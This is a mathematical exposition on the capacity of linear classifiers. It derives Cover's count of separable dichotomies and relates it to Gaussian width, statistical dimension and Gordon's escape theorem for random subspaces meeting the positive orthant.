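# Gaussian Width, Statistical Dimension and the Capacity of Linear Classifiers

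## Linear classifiers, capacity and Cover's count

A linear classifier assigns each point to one of two classes according to which side of a hyperplane the point lies on. Its capacity is the number of points, relative to the dimension of the space, that it can classify correctly when the labels are arbitrary. Engineers first found this number by counting, and physicists later derived it using methods from the theory of disordered materials. It can also be derived in convex geometry from the size of a cone. Gaussian width and statistical dimension both measure that size, and they can be used even in problems where nobody has found a way to count.

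The points lie in N-dimensional space, and the classifier is a weight vector w with N entries. It labels a point x as +1 when the inner product w·x is positive and −1 when it is negative. The points with w·x = 0 form the separating hyperplane, which passes through the origin and has w as its normal. This classifier is also called a perceptron or a linear threshold unit. Practical problems often need a hyperplane that misses the origin, with the rule w·x > t for some threshold t. Appending a constant coordinate 1 to every point reduces that case to a hyperplane through the origin in N + 1 dimensions.

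### Three points in the plane

Take a = (2, 1), b = (1, 2) and c = (−1, 1). A dichotomy assigns +1 or −1 to every point, so three points have 2³ = 8 dichotomies. The dichotomy with a and b positive and c negative is linearly separable because w = (1, 0) gives the inner products 2, 1 and −1, whose signs match the labels. No w separates the dichotomy with a and c positive and b negative, because b = a + c, so w·b = w·a + w·c is positive whenever w·a and w·c are. The opposite labelling is not separable for the same reason, and the other six dichotomies are all separable.

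Separable dichotomies differ in how far the points can be kept from a separating hyperplane. The margin of a classifier is the smallest value of label times inner product over all the points. Doubling w would double this value without moving the hyperplane, so the definition needs a fixed length for w. If w has length one, label times inner product is the point's distance from the hyperplane, negative if the point is on the wrong side. In the example the three values are 2, 1 and 1, so the margin is 1, and no other direction of w gives a larger margin. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, instead fix the squared length of w at N and require label times inner product to be at least κ for every point. The count below is for κ = 0 and requires only that each point lie strictly on its correct side.

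### The count

How many of the 2^P dichotomies of P points are separable? The answer usually bears the name of Thomas Cover, whose paper on it appeared in 1965. A year earlier Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had already set out the result in a report for the US Air Force. If C(P, N) stands for the number of separable dichotomies, then

C(P, N) = 2 · { (P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1) }.

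Here (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n, and is zero when k exceeds n. For the three points above, the formula gives 2 · (1 + 2) = 6, which is the correct count.

The formula holds for points in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. In the plane this forbids two points on one line through the origin; in three dimensions it also forbids three points on one plane through the origin. Moving the points while keeping them in general position can change which dichotomies are separable, but not how many. Random points satisfy the condition with probability one as long as their distribution puts no mass on any hyperplane through the origin.

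The corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), are not in general position. Opposite corners are negatives of each other and must receive opposite labels, so only 4 dichotomies are separable, compared with 8 for four points in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, bound the number of separable dichotomies more generally. Let r be the dimension of the span of the points, and s the largest number such that every s of them are linearly independent. When s is positive and smaller than r, the count lies strictly between C(P, s) and C(P, r). For the square, s = 1 and r = 2, so the bounds are 2 and 8, and the actual count of 4 lies between them.

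Adding a threshold raises the number of separable dichotomies of the square's four corners to C(4, 3) = 14 of 16, because the corners are in general position in three dimensions once the constant coordinate is appended. The two exceptions are the exclusive-or function, which is positive when exactly one of the two inputs is, and its negation. *On the capacity of neural networks* (Cruciani, 2022) gives a short proof: adding the conditions at the two corners with equal inputs shows that the threshold must be positive, while adding those at the other two shows that it must be negative.

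Cover's proof adds one point at a time. Suppose P points have C(P, N) separable dichotomies and a new point x arrives. Every old separable dichotomy extends to x with at least one label. It extends with both labels exactly when some hyperplane that realises it passes through x. If there is such a hyperplane, a slight tilt puts x on either side. Conversely, the weight vectors that realise the old dichotomy form a connected set, so if w·x is positive for one of them and negative for another, it must vanish somewhere in between. It remains to count the dichotomies with a hyperplane through x. Their weight vectors are orthogonal to x and so lie in a space of N − 1 dimensions, where only the projections of the old points matter. These projections are again in general position, so there are C(P, N−1) such dichotomies, and each of them counts twice:

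C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1).

A single point can take either label, so C(1, N) = 2 for every N ≥ 1, and C(P, 0) = 0. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi, 2019) solves the recursion by following paths back from (P, N) to a single point. Each of the P − 1 steps either keeps the dimension or lowers it by one. There are (P−1 choose k) paths that lower it k times, and each contributes 2 if at least one dimension is left. Summing these contributions gives C(P, N) = 2 Σₖ₌₀ᴺ⁻¹ (P−1 choose k).

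The case P = 4, N = 2 can be counted by hand. Adding d = (−2, 1) to the three points above gives four points a, b, c, d in counter-clockwise order, all above the horizontal axis. When w points straight up, all four inner products are positive. As w turns clockwise, the label of d changes first, then those of c, b and a, until w points down and every label is negative. The second half-turn changes them back in the same order. Written in the order a, b, c, d, the labels are ++++, +++−, ++−−, +−−−, −−−−, −−−+, −−++ and −+++, which are 8 of the 16 dichotomies. The recursion gives the same count, since C(4, 2) = C(3, 2) + C(3, 1) = 6 + 2.

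In all eight labellings, the sign changes at most once along the row. There are two choices for the first sign, one way to have no change and three places to have one, which gives 2 · (1 + 3). The same reading of the formula works in any dimension. If the P points lie on the curve (1, t, t², …, t^(N−1)), each at a different value of t, then w·x is a polynomial in t of degree at most N − 1. Such a polynomial changes sign at most N − 1 times, and for any choice of N − 1 or fewer places, some such polynomial changes sign at exactly those places. The separable labellings are therefore exactly those with at most N − 1 changes of sign, and 2 · (P−1 choose k) labellings have exactly k changes. Points on this curve are in general position, so any other P points in general position have the same number of separable labellings.

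### Why the capacity is a threshold

The fraction of dichotomies that are separable is C(P, N)/2^P. It is one up to P = N and exactly one half at P = 2N, in every dimension. To see why it is one half, consider the 2N binomial coefficients (2N−1 choose k), for k from 0 to 2N − 1, which sum to 2^(2N−1). They are symmetric, so the first N sum to half of that, 2^(2N−2). Cover's formula doubles the sum of these first N, which gives C(2N, N) = 2 · 2^(2N−2) = 2^(2N−1), half of the 2^(2N) dichotomies.

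Between these values, the fraction is the probability that P − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than N heads. The expected number of heads is (P − 1)/2, and the typical deviation from it grows only as the square root of P. When N is large, the fraction therefore depends almost entirely on whether P/2 is below or above N. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, replaces the binomial coefficients with a Gaussian curve and obtains the approximation ½ · (1 + erf(N√(2/P) − √(P/2))), where erf is the error function, which rises from −1 to 1. The drop around P/N = 2 becomes steeper as the dimension N grows. Between P/N = 1.8 and P/N = 2.2, the fraction falls from 69 per cent to 33 per cent in dimension 10, from 93 per cent to 9 per cent in dimension 100, and from about 99.9999 per cent to about 0.001 per cent in dimension 1,000.

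This is why it makes sense to define a capacity in terms of the load P/N. The capacity α is the largest load at which a random dichotomy is still separable with high probability in large dimensions. For points with random labels and no margin, it equals 2. At finite N, the definition needs a cut-off. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) uses the largest P at which at least half of the dichotomies are separable, and justifies this choice by how sharply the fraction of separable dichotomies drops.

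The capacity differs from the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest P for which some set of P points has all of its dichotomies separable. For a hyperplane through the origin, this dimension is N, half the number of points at capacity. Cruciani defines the capacity by requiring all dichotomies to be separable and gives its value as 2, but that definition yields 1.

Cover also derives 2N in another way. Suppose random points with random labels are added one at a time until they are no longer separable. The largest number of points that is still separable has the same distribution as the number of tosses of a fair coin up to and including the Nth tail, so its mean is 2N. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) contains a proof that for any set of at least (2 + ε)N points, whether or not they are in general position, a random dichotomy is separable with a probability that is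 exponentially small in N. Special arrangements of points can lower the capacity, but they cannot raise it when the labels are random.

### Cones, polars and projections

The next steps need a few notions from convex geometry, which we use as *Living on the Edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013) does. A convex cone is a convex set that contains every positive multiple of each of its points. In the plane, the typical example is a wedge with its tip at the origin, such as the one covering all directions between 0 and 60 degrees. A ray from the origin, a line through the origin and a half-plane bounded by such a line are also convex cones. In P dimensions, the positive orthant, which is the set of vectors with no negative entry, is a convex cone. For P = 2 it is the quarter-plane.

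The polar cone of a cone K consists of all vectors that make an angle of at least 90 degrees with every vector of K, which means their inner products with vectors of K are never positive. If K is the wedge from 0 to 60 degrees, its polar is the wedge from 150 to 270 degrees. The angles of a wedge and its polar add up to 180 degrees, so a narrower wedge has a wider polar. The dual cone is the mirror image of the polar through the origin, so its vectors never have a negative inner product with a vector of K. In this example, the dual is the wedge from −30 to 90 degrees. The quarter-plane is its own dual.

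Dual cones describe which classifiers separate a set of labeled points. In the separable example above, reversing the negative point c gives −c = (1, −1). A classifier must have a positive inner product with each of (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, −1). These three vectors generate a wedge of about 108 degrees, and the classifiers fill the interior of its dual, a wedge of about 72 degrees that contains (1, 0). In the inseparable example, the three vectors are (2, 1), (−1, −2) and (−1, 1), which surround the origin. They generate the whole plane, whose dual contains only the origin, so no classifier separates the points.

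The projection of a vector onto a closed convex cone is the point of the cone nearest to it. Projecting onto the quarter-plane of vectors with no negative entry replaces each negative entry with zero, so (3, −2) projects to (3, 0), (−1, −2) projects to the origin, and (3, 2) is unchanged. Subtracting the projection from the original vector gives that vector's projection onto the polar cone. For example, (3, −2) minus (3, 0) is (0, −2), which lies in the polar cone, the quarter-plane of vectors with no positive entry.

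A standard Gaussian vector g has independent normal entries with mean zero and variance one. Its distribution is unchanged by rotation, so in the plane g falls in the quarter-plane with probability one quarter. Its average squared length in the plane is 2. The statistical dimension of a cone is the average squared length of the projection of g onto that cone.

### Separability as a subspace meeting an orthant

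A weight vector w separates a dichotomy when the label times w·x is positive for every point x. Equivalently, w has a positive inner product with every signed point, which is the point multiplied by its label. Stacking the P signed points as rows gives a matrix Z with N columns, and the entries of Zw are the P inner products. As w runs through N-dimensional space, Zw runs through the range of Z, a subspace of P-dimensional space that has dimension N when P is at least N and the points are in general position. A separating w exists exactly when this subspace meets the interior of the positive orthant.

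The three points in the plane give an example of each outcome. With a and b positive and c negative, Z has rows (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, −1), and w = (1, 0) gives Zw = (2, 1, 1), which is inside the positive orthant. With a and c positive and b negative, the rows are (2, 1), (−1, −2) and (−1, 1). These rows sum to zero, so the entries of Zw sum to zero for every w, and the range of Z is a plane that meets the positive orthant only at the origin.

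Other labellings of the same points correspond to other orthants. Cover also states the count as the number of orthants that a subspace meets, which is C(P, N) of the 2^P orthants for an N-dimensional subspace in general position in P-dimensional space. For example, a generic plane through the origin in three-dimensional space passes through six of the eight octants.

If the entries of the points are independent standard Gaussian variables, reversing the sign of a point does not change its distribution, so every labelling has the same probability of being separable, C(P, N)/2^P. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) uses this symmetry to turn Cover's count into a probability. The symmetry also lets us set all labels to +1. The range of Z is then a random subspace with no preferred direction, and the capacity problem is to find the probability that it meets a fixed cone, the open positive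 orthant. When P = 2 and N = 1, the subspace is a random line through the origin of the plane. It enters the open quarter-plane with probability one half, which agrees with Cover's count at P = 2N. The probability that a random subspace touches the orthant's boundary away from the origin without entering the interior is zero.

### Who asked the question

Cover was interested in machines for pattern recognition and wanted to explain why J. Koford and R. Brown had found in experiments that adaptive threshold devices could store about two random patterns per adjustable weight. According to Cover, the several people who had counted separable dichotomies before him all used variants of an argument by the Swiss geometer Ludwig Schläfli, who had asked into how many regions P hyperplanes through the origin divide a space. Cover also asked when the training points determine the label of a new point.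 For random dichotomies in the limit of large dimensions, a new point remains ambiguous with probability one up to P = 2N and with probability 1/(P/N − 1) after that, so at P = 3N half of all new points are still ambiguous.

In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated the volume of weight vectors that satisfy all the constraints with a margin κ. She used the replica method, a powerful but non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered magnets. Chung's *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2017) describes this volume as exponentially large in N below the capacity and vanishing above it. At zero margin the calculation gives a capacity of 2, in agreement with Cover. Rotondo and colleagues point out that Cover's count is exact in any finite dimension, whereas the replica calculation applies in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. However, Cover's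 technique long proved hard to extend beyond separating points.

The geometric results came from work on problems other than classification. Yehoram Gordon proved a comparison inequality for Gaussian processes in 1985, and in 1988 he used it to bound the probability that a random subspace misses a given set. Mark Rudelson and Roman Vershynin later applied that bound to compressed sensing, the recovery of a vector with few nonzero entries from a small number of random measurements. Experiments in compressed sensing showed the same kind of abrupt transition as Cover's count, and Amelunxen and colleagues set out to explain why it appears in so many convex problems with random data. Their central question was how likely a randomly rotated cone is to share a ray with a fixed one. Recovery in compressed sensing succeeds when a random subspace misses a certain cone, while a linear classifier exists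 when a random subspace hits the positive orthant.

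## Gaussian width and statistical dimension of a cone

The probability that a random subspace hits the positive orthant depends on the size of both. The size of a subspace is its dimension, but neither dimension nor volume is a useful measure for the orthant, which spans all P dimensions of its space yet fills only 1/2^P of the volume. Gaussian width and statistical dimension fall between these extremes, and both measure how far a cone reaches, on average, in the direction of a random Gaussian vector. Let d be the dimension of the space that contains the cone. For the orthant in the capacity problem, d = P rather than N.

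### The width of a set

*Estimation in High Dimensions* (Vershynin, 2014) defines the width of a bounded set K in the direction of a unit vector u as the thickness of the thinnest slab that contains K and has both faces perpendicular to u. This width is the largest value of u·x over points x in K minus the smallest. Its average over all directions u is the mean width of K.

Most calculations become easier if a standard Gaussian vector g replaces u, because the entries of g are independent. The direction of g is uniformly distributed and independent of its length, so the change only multiplies the mean width by the average length of g, which is slightly less than √d. The largest value of g·x and the negative of the smallest have the same distribution, so half of the result is

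ω(K) = E[ max of g·x over x in K ],

where E denotes the average over g. This is the Gaussian width.

A single point has width zero, since g·x averages to zero. The pair u and −u has width √(2/π), about 0.80, which is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. For the unit sphere of a k-dimensional subspace, the largest inner product is the length of the projection of g onto the subspace, so the width is just under √k. The squared width is therefore close to k, which is why it is read as a dimension.

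Sets that span the whole space can still have a small width. A bound in Nobel (2023), *Gaussian Mean Width and Effective Dimension*, amounts to ω² ≤ 2 log n for n points in the unit ball, so a million points have a squared width of at most 28 in any number of dimensions. The unit vectors with at most s nonzero entries have a squared width of order s log(2d/s), which can be far below d. Vershynin calls the squared width an effective dimension. Perturbing the set slightly changes the squared width only slightly, but it can raise the linear dimension from 1 to d.

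Translating a set, rotating it or replacing it with its convex hull does not change its width. The hull has the same width because g·x is linear in x, so for every point of the hull, some point of the original set gives a value of g·x at least as large.

### From sets to cones

A cone is unbounded, so the largest value of g·x over a cone is either zero or infinite. The usual remedy is to keep only the vectors of length one. The Gaussian width of a cone C is then ω(C ∩ S), where S is the unit sphere. The statistical dimension, as defined earlier, needs no such truncation. With Π(g) for the projection of g onto C, it is

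δ(C) = E[ ‖Π(g)‖² ].

The two quantities are closely related, because ‖Π(g)‖ is the largest inner product of g with any vector of C of length at most one. Let g = p + q, where p is the projection onto C and q is the projection onto the polar cone. Every y in C satisfies q·y ≤ 0, so g·y ≤ p·y ≤ ‖p‖ whenever y has length at most one. If p is not zero, y = p/‖p‖ attains this bound, because p and q are perpendicular. For g = (3, −2) and the quarter-plane, the best y is (1, 0), and the inner product is 3. Statistical dimension is thus the average of a squared width, whereas ω² is the square of an average width.

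### Conventions that change the numbers

Vershynin and Nobel define Gaussian mean width by the full thickness of the slab, which is 2ω. *Gaussian Width of Convex Sets via Integral Decompositions* (Pathak and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) uses the half-width ω. Effective dimension depends on the square of the width, so for a k-dimensional unit ball it is about k with the half-width and about 4k with the full width. By Vershynin's definition the unit ball has width 2E‖g‖, which is the value in Nobel's notes, but Vershynin's own example gives E‖g‖, without the factor of 2.

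Definitions also differ in whether they take the maximum over the unit sphere or the unit ball. *On the Error in Phase Transition Computations for Compressed Sensing* (Daei, Haddadi and colleagues, 2018) uses the ball, for which the width of a cone is exactly E‖Π(g)‖. The difference is largest for small cones. A ray meets the sphere at one point, so its width over the sphere is 0. Over the ball, its width is the mean of the positive part of a standard normal variable, about 0.40. The square of this width is about 0.16, while the ray's statistical dimension is 0.5.

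Notation also differs between sources. Amelunxen and colleagues write w for Gaussian width and use ω(C) for the square root of the smaller of δ(C) and d − δ(C), which sets the scale of a transition region. Here ω always means the half-width, and for a cone it means the half-width of the cone's intersection with the unit sphere.

### Rules of calculation

Amelunxen and colleagues collect the properties that make statistical dimension easy to work with, and most of the proofs take a line or two. The first is that the statistical dimensions of a cone and its polar add up to d. The projections of g onto the two cones are perpendicular and sum to g, so their squared lengths add up to ‖g‖², whose average is d. For example, if g = (3, −2) and the cone is the quarter-plane, the squared lengths are 9 and 4, which add up to ‖g‖² = 13.

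Statistical dimension also adds over products. The product of two cones C and D consists of all pairs (x, y) with x in C and y in D. Projecting a pair onto the product means projecting each part separately, so the squared lengths add and δ(C × D) = δ(C) + δ(D). If D contains only the origin, then δ(D) = 0, so placing a cone in a larger space does not change its statistical dimension.

If a cone C lies inside a cone D, the statistical dimension of C is at most that of D, because the maximum of g·y over vectors y of length at most one cannot fall when y may range over D instead of C. Rotating a cone does not change its statistical dimension, because the distribution of g is unchanged by rotation.

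The last rule ties the two measures together. For every closed convex cone that contains at least one ray,

δ(C) − 1 ≤ ω(C ∩ S)² ≤ δ(C).

The right-hand inequality holds because replacing the sphere with the ball can only increase the maximum, and the square of an average never exceeds the average of the square. The proof of the left-hand inequality uses Z, the maximum of g·y over the unit vectors y in C. If g lies outside the polar cone, then Z = ‖Π(g)‖, and if g lies inside it, then Π(g) = 0, so ‖Π(g)‖² ≤ Z² in both cases. Taking expectations gives δ(C) ≤ E[Z²] = ω² + Var(Z). Since Z changes by at most the distance g moves, a standard inequality for Gaussian variables shows that Var(Z) is at most 1.

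A gap of at most 1 is negligible when the statistical dimension is in the hundreds, so results in terms of Gaussian width can be converted to statistical dimension, and back, with almost no loss. The gap does matter for small cones, such as a ray.

### The statistical dimension of some common cones

These rules, with a little integration, give the following values.

| Cone | Statistical dimension |
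|---|---|
| Subspace of dimension k | k |
| Ray | 1/2 |
| Half-space of R^d | d − 1/2 |
| Positive orthant of R^d | d/2 |
| Vectors in R^d with s chosen entries nonnegative and the others free | d − s/2 |
| Planar wedge of angle β, up to 180 degrees | 1/2 + β/π, with β in radians |
| Circular cone of half-angle θ in R^d | about d sin²θ |
| Vectors in R^d with entries in increasing order | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d |
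| Positive-semidefinite symmetric n × n matrices | n(n + 1)/4 |

The projection of g onto a k-dimensional subspace is a standard Gaussian vector in k dimensions, so its average squared length is k. The projection onto a ray is the component of g along the ray if that component is positive, and zero otherwise. By symmetry, its average squared length is half that of a standard normal variable, or 1/2. The polar of a half-space is a ray, so the complement rule gives the half-space a statistical dimension of d − 1/2. The orthant is a product of d rays, so its statistical dimension is d/2. This value also follows from the orthant being its own dual, because a self-dual cone and its polar have equal statistical dimensions that sum to d. The cone of positive-semidefinite n × n matrices is also self-dual, and symmetric n × n matrices form a space of dimension n(n + 1)/2, so the cone's statistical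 dimension is n(n + 1)/4.

For the wedge, the projection of g depends on where g lands. It falls inside the wedge with probability β/2π, and its average squared length there is 2. It falls in one of the two quarter-planes alongside the boundary rays with probability 1/2, and the projection then keeps only the component along the ray, whose average square is 1. In the remaining region, the polar cone, the projection is zero. The statistical dimension is therefore 2 · β/2π + 1/2 = 1/2 + β/π. In the earlier example of three points in the plane, this gives 0.90 for the 72-degree wedge of classifiers and 1.10 for the 108-degree wedge of signed points, which add up to 2, as they must.

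A circular cone contains every vector within an angle θ of a fixed axis. In high dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to the axis, so its angle to the nearest ray of the cone is close to 90° − θ. Projection therefore keeps a fraction of about cos²(90° − θ) = sin²θ of the squared length. The squared length averages d, so the statistical dimension is about d sin²θ. Amelunxen and colleagues prove that the error in this estimate stays bounded as d grows, and find that it is approximately cos 2θ. With θ = 30° and d = 64, the corrected value is 16 + 0.5 = 16.5, which matches the mean that McCoy and Tropp (2013) compute from exact formulas in *From Steiner Formulas for Cones to Concentration of Intrinsic Volumes*. The correction is less accurate at the extremes. At θ = 0, where the cone is a ray, the corrected formula gives 1 instead of 1/2.

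Cones of very different shapes can have the same statistical dimension. A circular cone of half-angle 45 degrees is round and the orthant has d sharp edges along the axes, but both have statistical dimension d/2. The cone of vectors with entries in increasing order has a much smaller statistical dimension, about 5.2 for d = 100, even though it spans all 100 dimensions.

### Intrinsic volumes, and why one number is enough

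For the wedge, we sorted Gaussian vectors by the part of the cone on which their projections land. We can do the same for any polyhedral cone, meaning one bounded by finitely many hyperplanes. Its faces are the origin, the edges, the two-dimensional faces and so on up to the cone itself. The k-th conic intrinsic volume v_k is the probability that the projection of g lands in the interior of a face of dimension k. These d + 1 numbers sum to one, so they form a probability distribution over the dimensions from 0 to d.

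For the wedge, v₀ = 1/2 − β/2π, v₁ = 1/2 and v₂ = β/2π. For the orthant, the dimension of the face is the number of positive entries of g, so v_k is the probability of k heads in d tosses of a fair coin. In three dimensions the values are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. A k-dimensional subspace has only one face, so v_k = 1 and the other values are 0. The polar cone has the same numbers in reverse order.

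The mean of this distribution is the statistical dimension. Suppose the projection lands on a face of dimension k. That event restricts the direction of the projection within the k-dimensional span of the face, but the length of a Gaussian vector is independent of its direction. The squared length therefore has the same distribution as that of an unrestricted Gaussian vector in k dimensions, a chi-square distribution with mean k and variance 2k. Averaging over the faces gives

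δ(C) = v₁ + 2v₂ + 3v₃ + … + d·v_d.

A circular cone has no faces of intermediate dimension, so its intrinsic volumes are taken as limits of those of polyhedral cones that approximate it. The formula for the mean still holds, and Amelunxen and colleagues use it to argue that statistical dimension is the natural extension of linear dimension to cones. Given one further technical condition, statistical dimension is the only measure that agrees with linear dimension on subspaces and is continuous, unchanged by rotation and additive. Additive means that if the union of two cones is convex, the values for the union and the intersection add up to the sum of the values for the two cones. For example, two adjacent wedges of angles β and γ have a union with statistical dimension 1/2 + (β + γ)/π and share a ray with statistical dimension 1/2. These add up to the sum for the two wedges.

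An exact formula for the probability that a randomly rotated cone meets a fixed one, the conic kinematic formula, involves all the intrinsic volumes of both cones. These are known only for a few families of cones. One number can replace them because the distribution is always narrow. Let V be a random dimension drawn with probabilities v₀, …, v_d. The squared length ‖Π(g)‖² has variance

Var ‖Π(g)‖² = Var V + 2δ(C),

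where the first term comes from the varying dimension of the face and the second from the chi-square variation on each face. The squared length cannot vary much, however. Its gradient with respect to g is 2Π(g), and the Gaussian Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of a smooth function of g by the average squared length of its gradient, which is 4δ(C). Subtracting 2δ(C) leaves Var V ≤ 2δ(C). The same argument for the polar cone gives Var V ≤ 2(d − δ(C)), so the smaller of the two bounds applies.

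The standard deviation of V is therefore at most √d, while V ranges from 0 to d. A uniform distribution over the same range would have a standard deviation of about 0.29d. For the circular cone of 30 degrees in 64 dimensions, McCoy and Tropp find a variance of 23.25, where the bound is 33. The orthant has a variance of d/4, which is a quarter of its bound.

Large deviations are exponentially unlikely. If m is the smaller of δ(C) and d − δ(C), McCoy and Tropp prove that V differs from δ(C) by λ or more with probability at most

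2 exp( −(λ²/4) / (m + λ/3) ).

For the orthant in 10,000 dimensions, where δ is 5,000, this bound limits the chance of a deviation of 500 or more to about 1 in 90,000. The earlier bound of Amelunxen and colleagues gives 1.4 per cent for deviations above the mean alone. Both bounds are very loose for this cone, since 500 is ten standard deviations of the corresponding coin-tossing distribution, but they hold for every closed convex cone, including those whose intrinsic volumes nobody can compute. Almost all the probability lies within a few multiples of √m of the mean, so in questions about random intersections a cone behaves much like a subspace of dimension δ(C).

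### Estimating the statistical dimension by simulation

Few cones have a formula, and a cone built from the measured responses of a neural network will generally have none. The definition itself provides a numerical method:

1. Draw a standard Gaussian vector g in d dimensions.
2. Find the point y of the cone that minimises ‖g − y‖².
3. Record ‖y‖², repeat with fresh vectors, and average the results.

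The second step is a quadratic program if the cone is polyhedral. If the cone is described by linear inequalities, these are the constraints. If it consists of all nonnegative combinations of given vectors, the unknowns are the coefficients, and the problem is least squares with nonnegative coefficients. One can also project g onto the polar cone and subtract the result from g, which helps when the polar cone has the simpler description.

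The variance formula above also gives the sampling error. Since Var V is between 0 and 2δ, a single squared length has a variance between 2δ and 4δ, and the average of n independent draws has a standard error between √(2δ/n) and 2√(δ/n). With n = 4δ draws, the standard error is at most 1. For the orthant in 100 dimensions, where δ = 50, the variance of one draw is 125, so 100 draws give a standard error of 1.12, about 2 per cent of δ. The relative error of a single draw is at most 2/√δ, so cones with larger δ need fewer draws for the same relative precision.

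Part of this error comes from the random length of g. Amelunxen and colleagues also express δ as d times the average squared length of the projection of a random unit vector. This is equivalent to rescaling every g to length √d before projecting, which lowers the variance without changing the average. In the orthant example, the standard error drops from 1.12 to 0.86. The reduction is much larger when δ is close to d. For a half-space in 100 dimensions, the standard deviation of one draw falls from 14.1 to about 1.1.

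Averaging lengths instead of squared lengths gives an estimate of the Gaussian width. Vershynin points out that even one draw of g usually gives a good estimate, because the maximum of g·x varies little from draw to draw. The square of the average length underestimates δ by the variance of the length, which is at most 1.

Daei and colleagues estimate statistical dimensions in this way for a problem in compressed sensing. Their cone consists of the directions in which the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries does not increase. For a vector with 10 nonzero entries out of 1,000, they report a statistical dimension of 60.84, against a theoretical upper bound of 61.24. This estimate is exactly 7.8², and most of their other estimates are also squares of numbers with one decimal place. If they rounded the width before squaring it, the rounding alone could shift the estimate by almost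 0.8, twice the 0.4 gap between the estimate and the bound. Averaging the squared lengths directly avoids both this problem and the downward bias.

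## Capacity from the theorems of Gordon and Amelunxen

A linear classifier exists for P random points in N dimensions when a random N-dimensional subspace of P-dimensional space enters the positive orthant, a cone of statistical dimension P/2. Two subspaces in general position share a line when their dimensions add up to more than P, so if the orthant were a subspace of dimension P/2, a classifier would exist when N + P/2 > P, or P < 2N. Two theorems justify treating the orthant this way. Gordon's theorem uses Gaussian width and covers only the case in which the subspace does not enter the orthant, so deriving the capacity requires applying it twice. The theorem of Amelunxen and colleagues uses statistical dimension and covers both cases.

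### Gordon's escape theorem

Let S be a closed subset of the unit sphere in d dimensions, and let L be a random subspace of codimension k, which means that L has dimension d − k. All orientations of L are equally likely. Gordon (1988), in *On Milman's inequality and random subspaces which escape through a mesh*, treated S as a mesh and bounded the probability that L fails to escape through it. Write a_k for the average length of a standard Gaussian vector in k dimensions, which lies between k/√(k+1) and √k. In the form given in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the theorem is that whenever ω(S) < a_k,

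Pr(L meets S) ≤ (7/2) · exp( −(a_k − ω(S))² / 18 ).

The bound drops below 5 per cent once the width is 8.7 below a_k. This gap is the same in every dimension, while a_k grows like √k. So for large k, L misses S with high probability even if the width is below √k by only a small percentage.

If S is the unit sphere of an m-dimensional subspace, its width is just under √m. The condition is then roughly m < k, or m + (d − k) < d, which is the usual dimension count for two subspaces that meet only at the origin. Gordon's theorem extends this count to arbitrary sets by replacing the dimension with the squared width.

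Gordon's bound is of little use in low dimensions. For a random line through the origin of three-dimensional space, k = 2 and a₂ is about 1.25. If S is the cap of unit vectors within 30 degrees of the vertical, its width is about 0.63, and Gordon's upper bound on the probability that the line hits S is 3.4, which is uninformative because it exceeds 1. The actual probability is 13.4 per cent, twice the cap's share of the sphere's area, because a line through the origin crosses the sphere at two opposite points. Stojnic (2013), in *Meshes that trap random subspaces*, illustrates the theorem with such a cap but gives the probability as the cap's share alone.

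### The proof by comparison

The null space of a k × d matrix G with independent standard Gaussian entries is a random subspace of codimension k, so it can serve as L. It misses S exactly when Gx is nonzero for every x in S, which means that the minimum of ‖Gx‖ over S is positive. Since ‖Gx‖ is the maximum of u·Gx over unit vectors u in k dimensions, this quantity is a minimum over x of a maximum over u.

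For each pair (x, u), the number u·Gx is a normal random variable, and together these variables form a Gaussian process. Gordon compares it with a simpler process, g·x + h·u, where g and h are independent standard Gaussian vectors in d and k dimensions. In the simpler process, the minimum over x and the maximum over u can be taken separately. The largest value of h·u is ‖h‖, which has mean a_k, and the smallest value of g·x has mean −ω(S), so the min-max has mean a_k − ω(S).

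To compare the two processes, add an independent standard normal variable to every u·Gx. Both processes then have variance 2 at every pair. The covariance between the pairs (x, u) and (x′, u′) is (x·x′)(u·u′) + 1 for the original process and x·x′ + u·u′ for the simple one. Subtracting the second from the first gives

(1 − x·x′)(1 − u·u′),

which is never negative and vanishes when x = x′. For a fixed x, then, the two processes have the same covariances, while across different x the original variables are at least as strongly correlated as the simple ones. Variables that rise and fall together have a higher minimum on average than variables that vary separately. Gordon's comparison inequality makes this precise for a minimum of maxima, and since the added normal variable has mean zero, the result is

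E[ min of ‖Gx‖ over x in S ] ≥ a_k − ω(S).

It remains to pass from the average to a probability. Changing the entries of G by a total distance t, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, changes the minimum by at most t. A standard inequality for such functions of Gaussian variables limits the chance that the minimum falls t or more below its mean to exp(−t²/2). Setting t = a_k − ω(S) gives

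Pr(L meets S) ≤ exp( −(a_k − ω(S))² / 2 ),

with 1 and 2 in place of Gordon's 7/2 and 18. Bandeira, Mixon and Recht (2014), in *Compressive classification and the rare eclipse problem*, give this proof, which they adapted from earlier work on recovery from random measurements. The shortfall needed for 5 per cent is now 2.45 instead of 8.7. Stojnic described improving the constant 18 as an open problem, to the best of his knowledge, but the short argument above does it.

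### Two applications to the orthant

The squared width of a cone never exceeds its statistical dimension, so the width of the positive orthant in P dimensions is at most √(P/2). As before, Z is the matrix whose rows are the P signed points, and its entries are independent standard Gaussian variables.

The range of Z is a random subspace of dimension N and codimension P − N. Gordon's theorem implies that it misses the orthant with high probability if √(P/2) is sufficiently below √(P − N). Squaring gives P/2 < P − N, or P > 2N. If the range misses the orthant, no w makes every entry of Zw positive, so a random labelling is almost never separable when P is above 2N.

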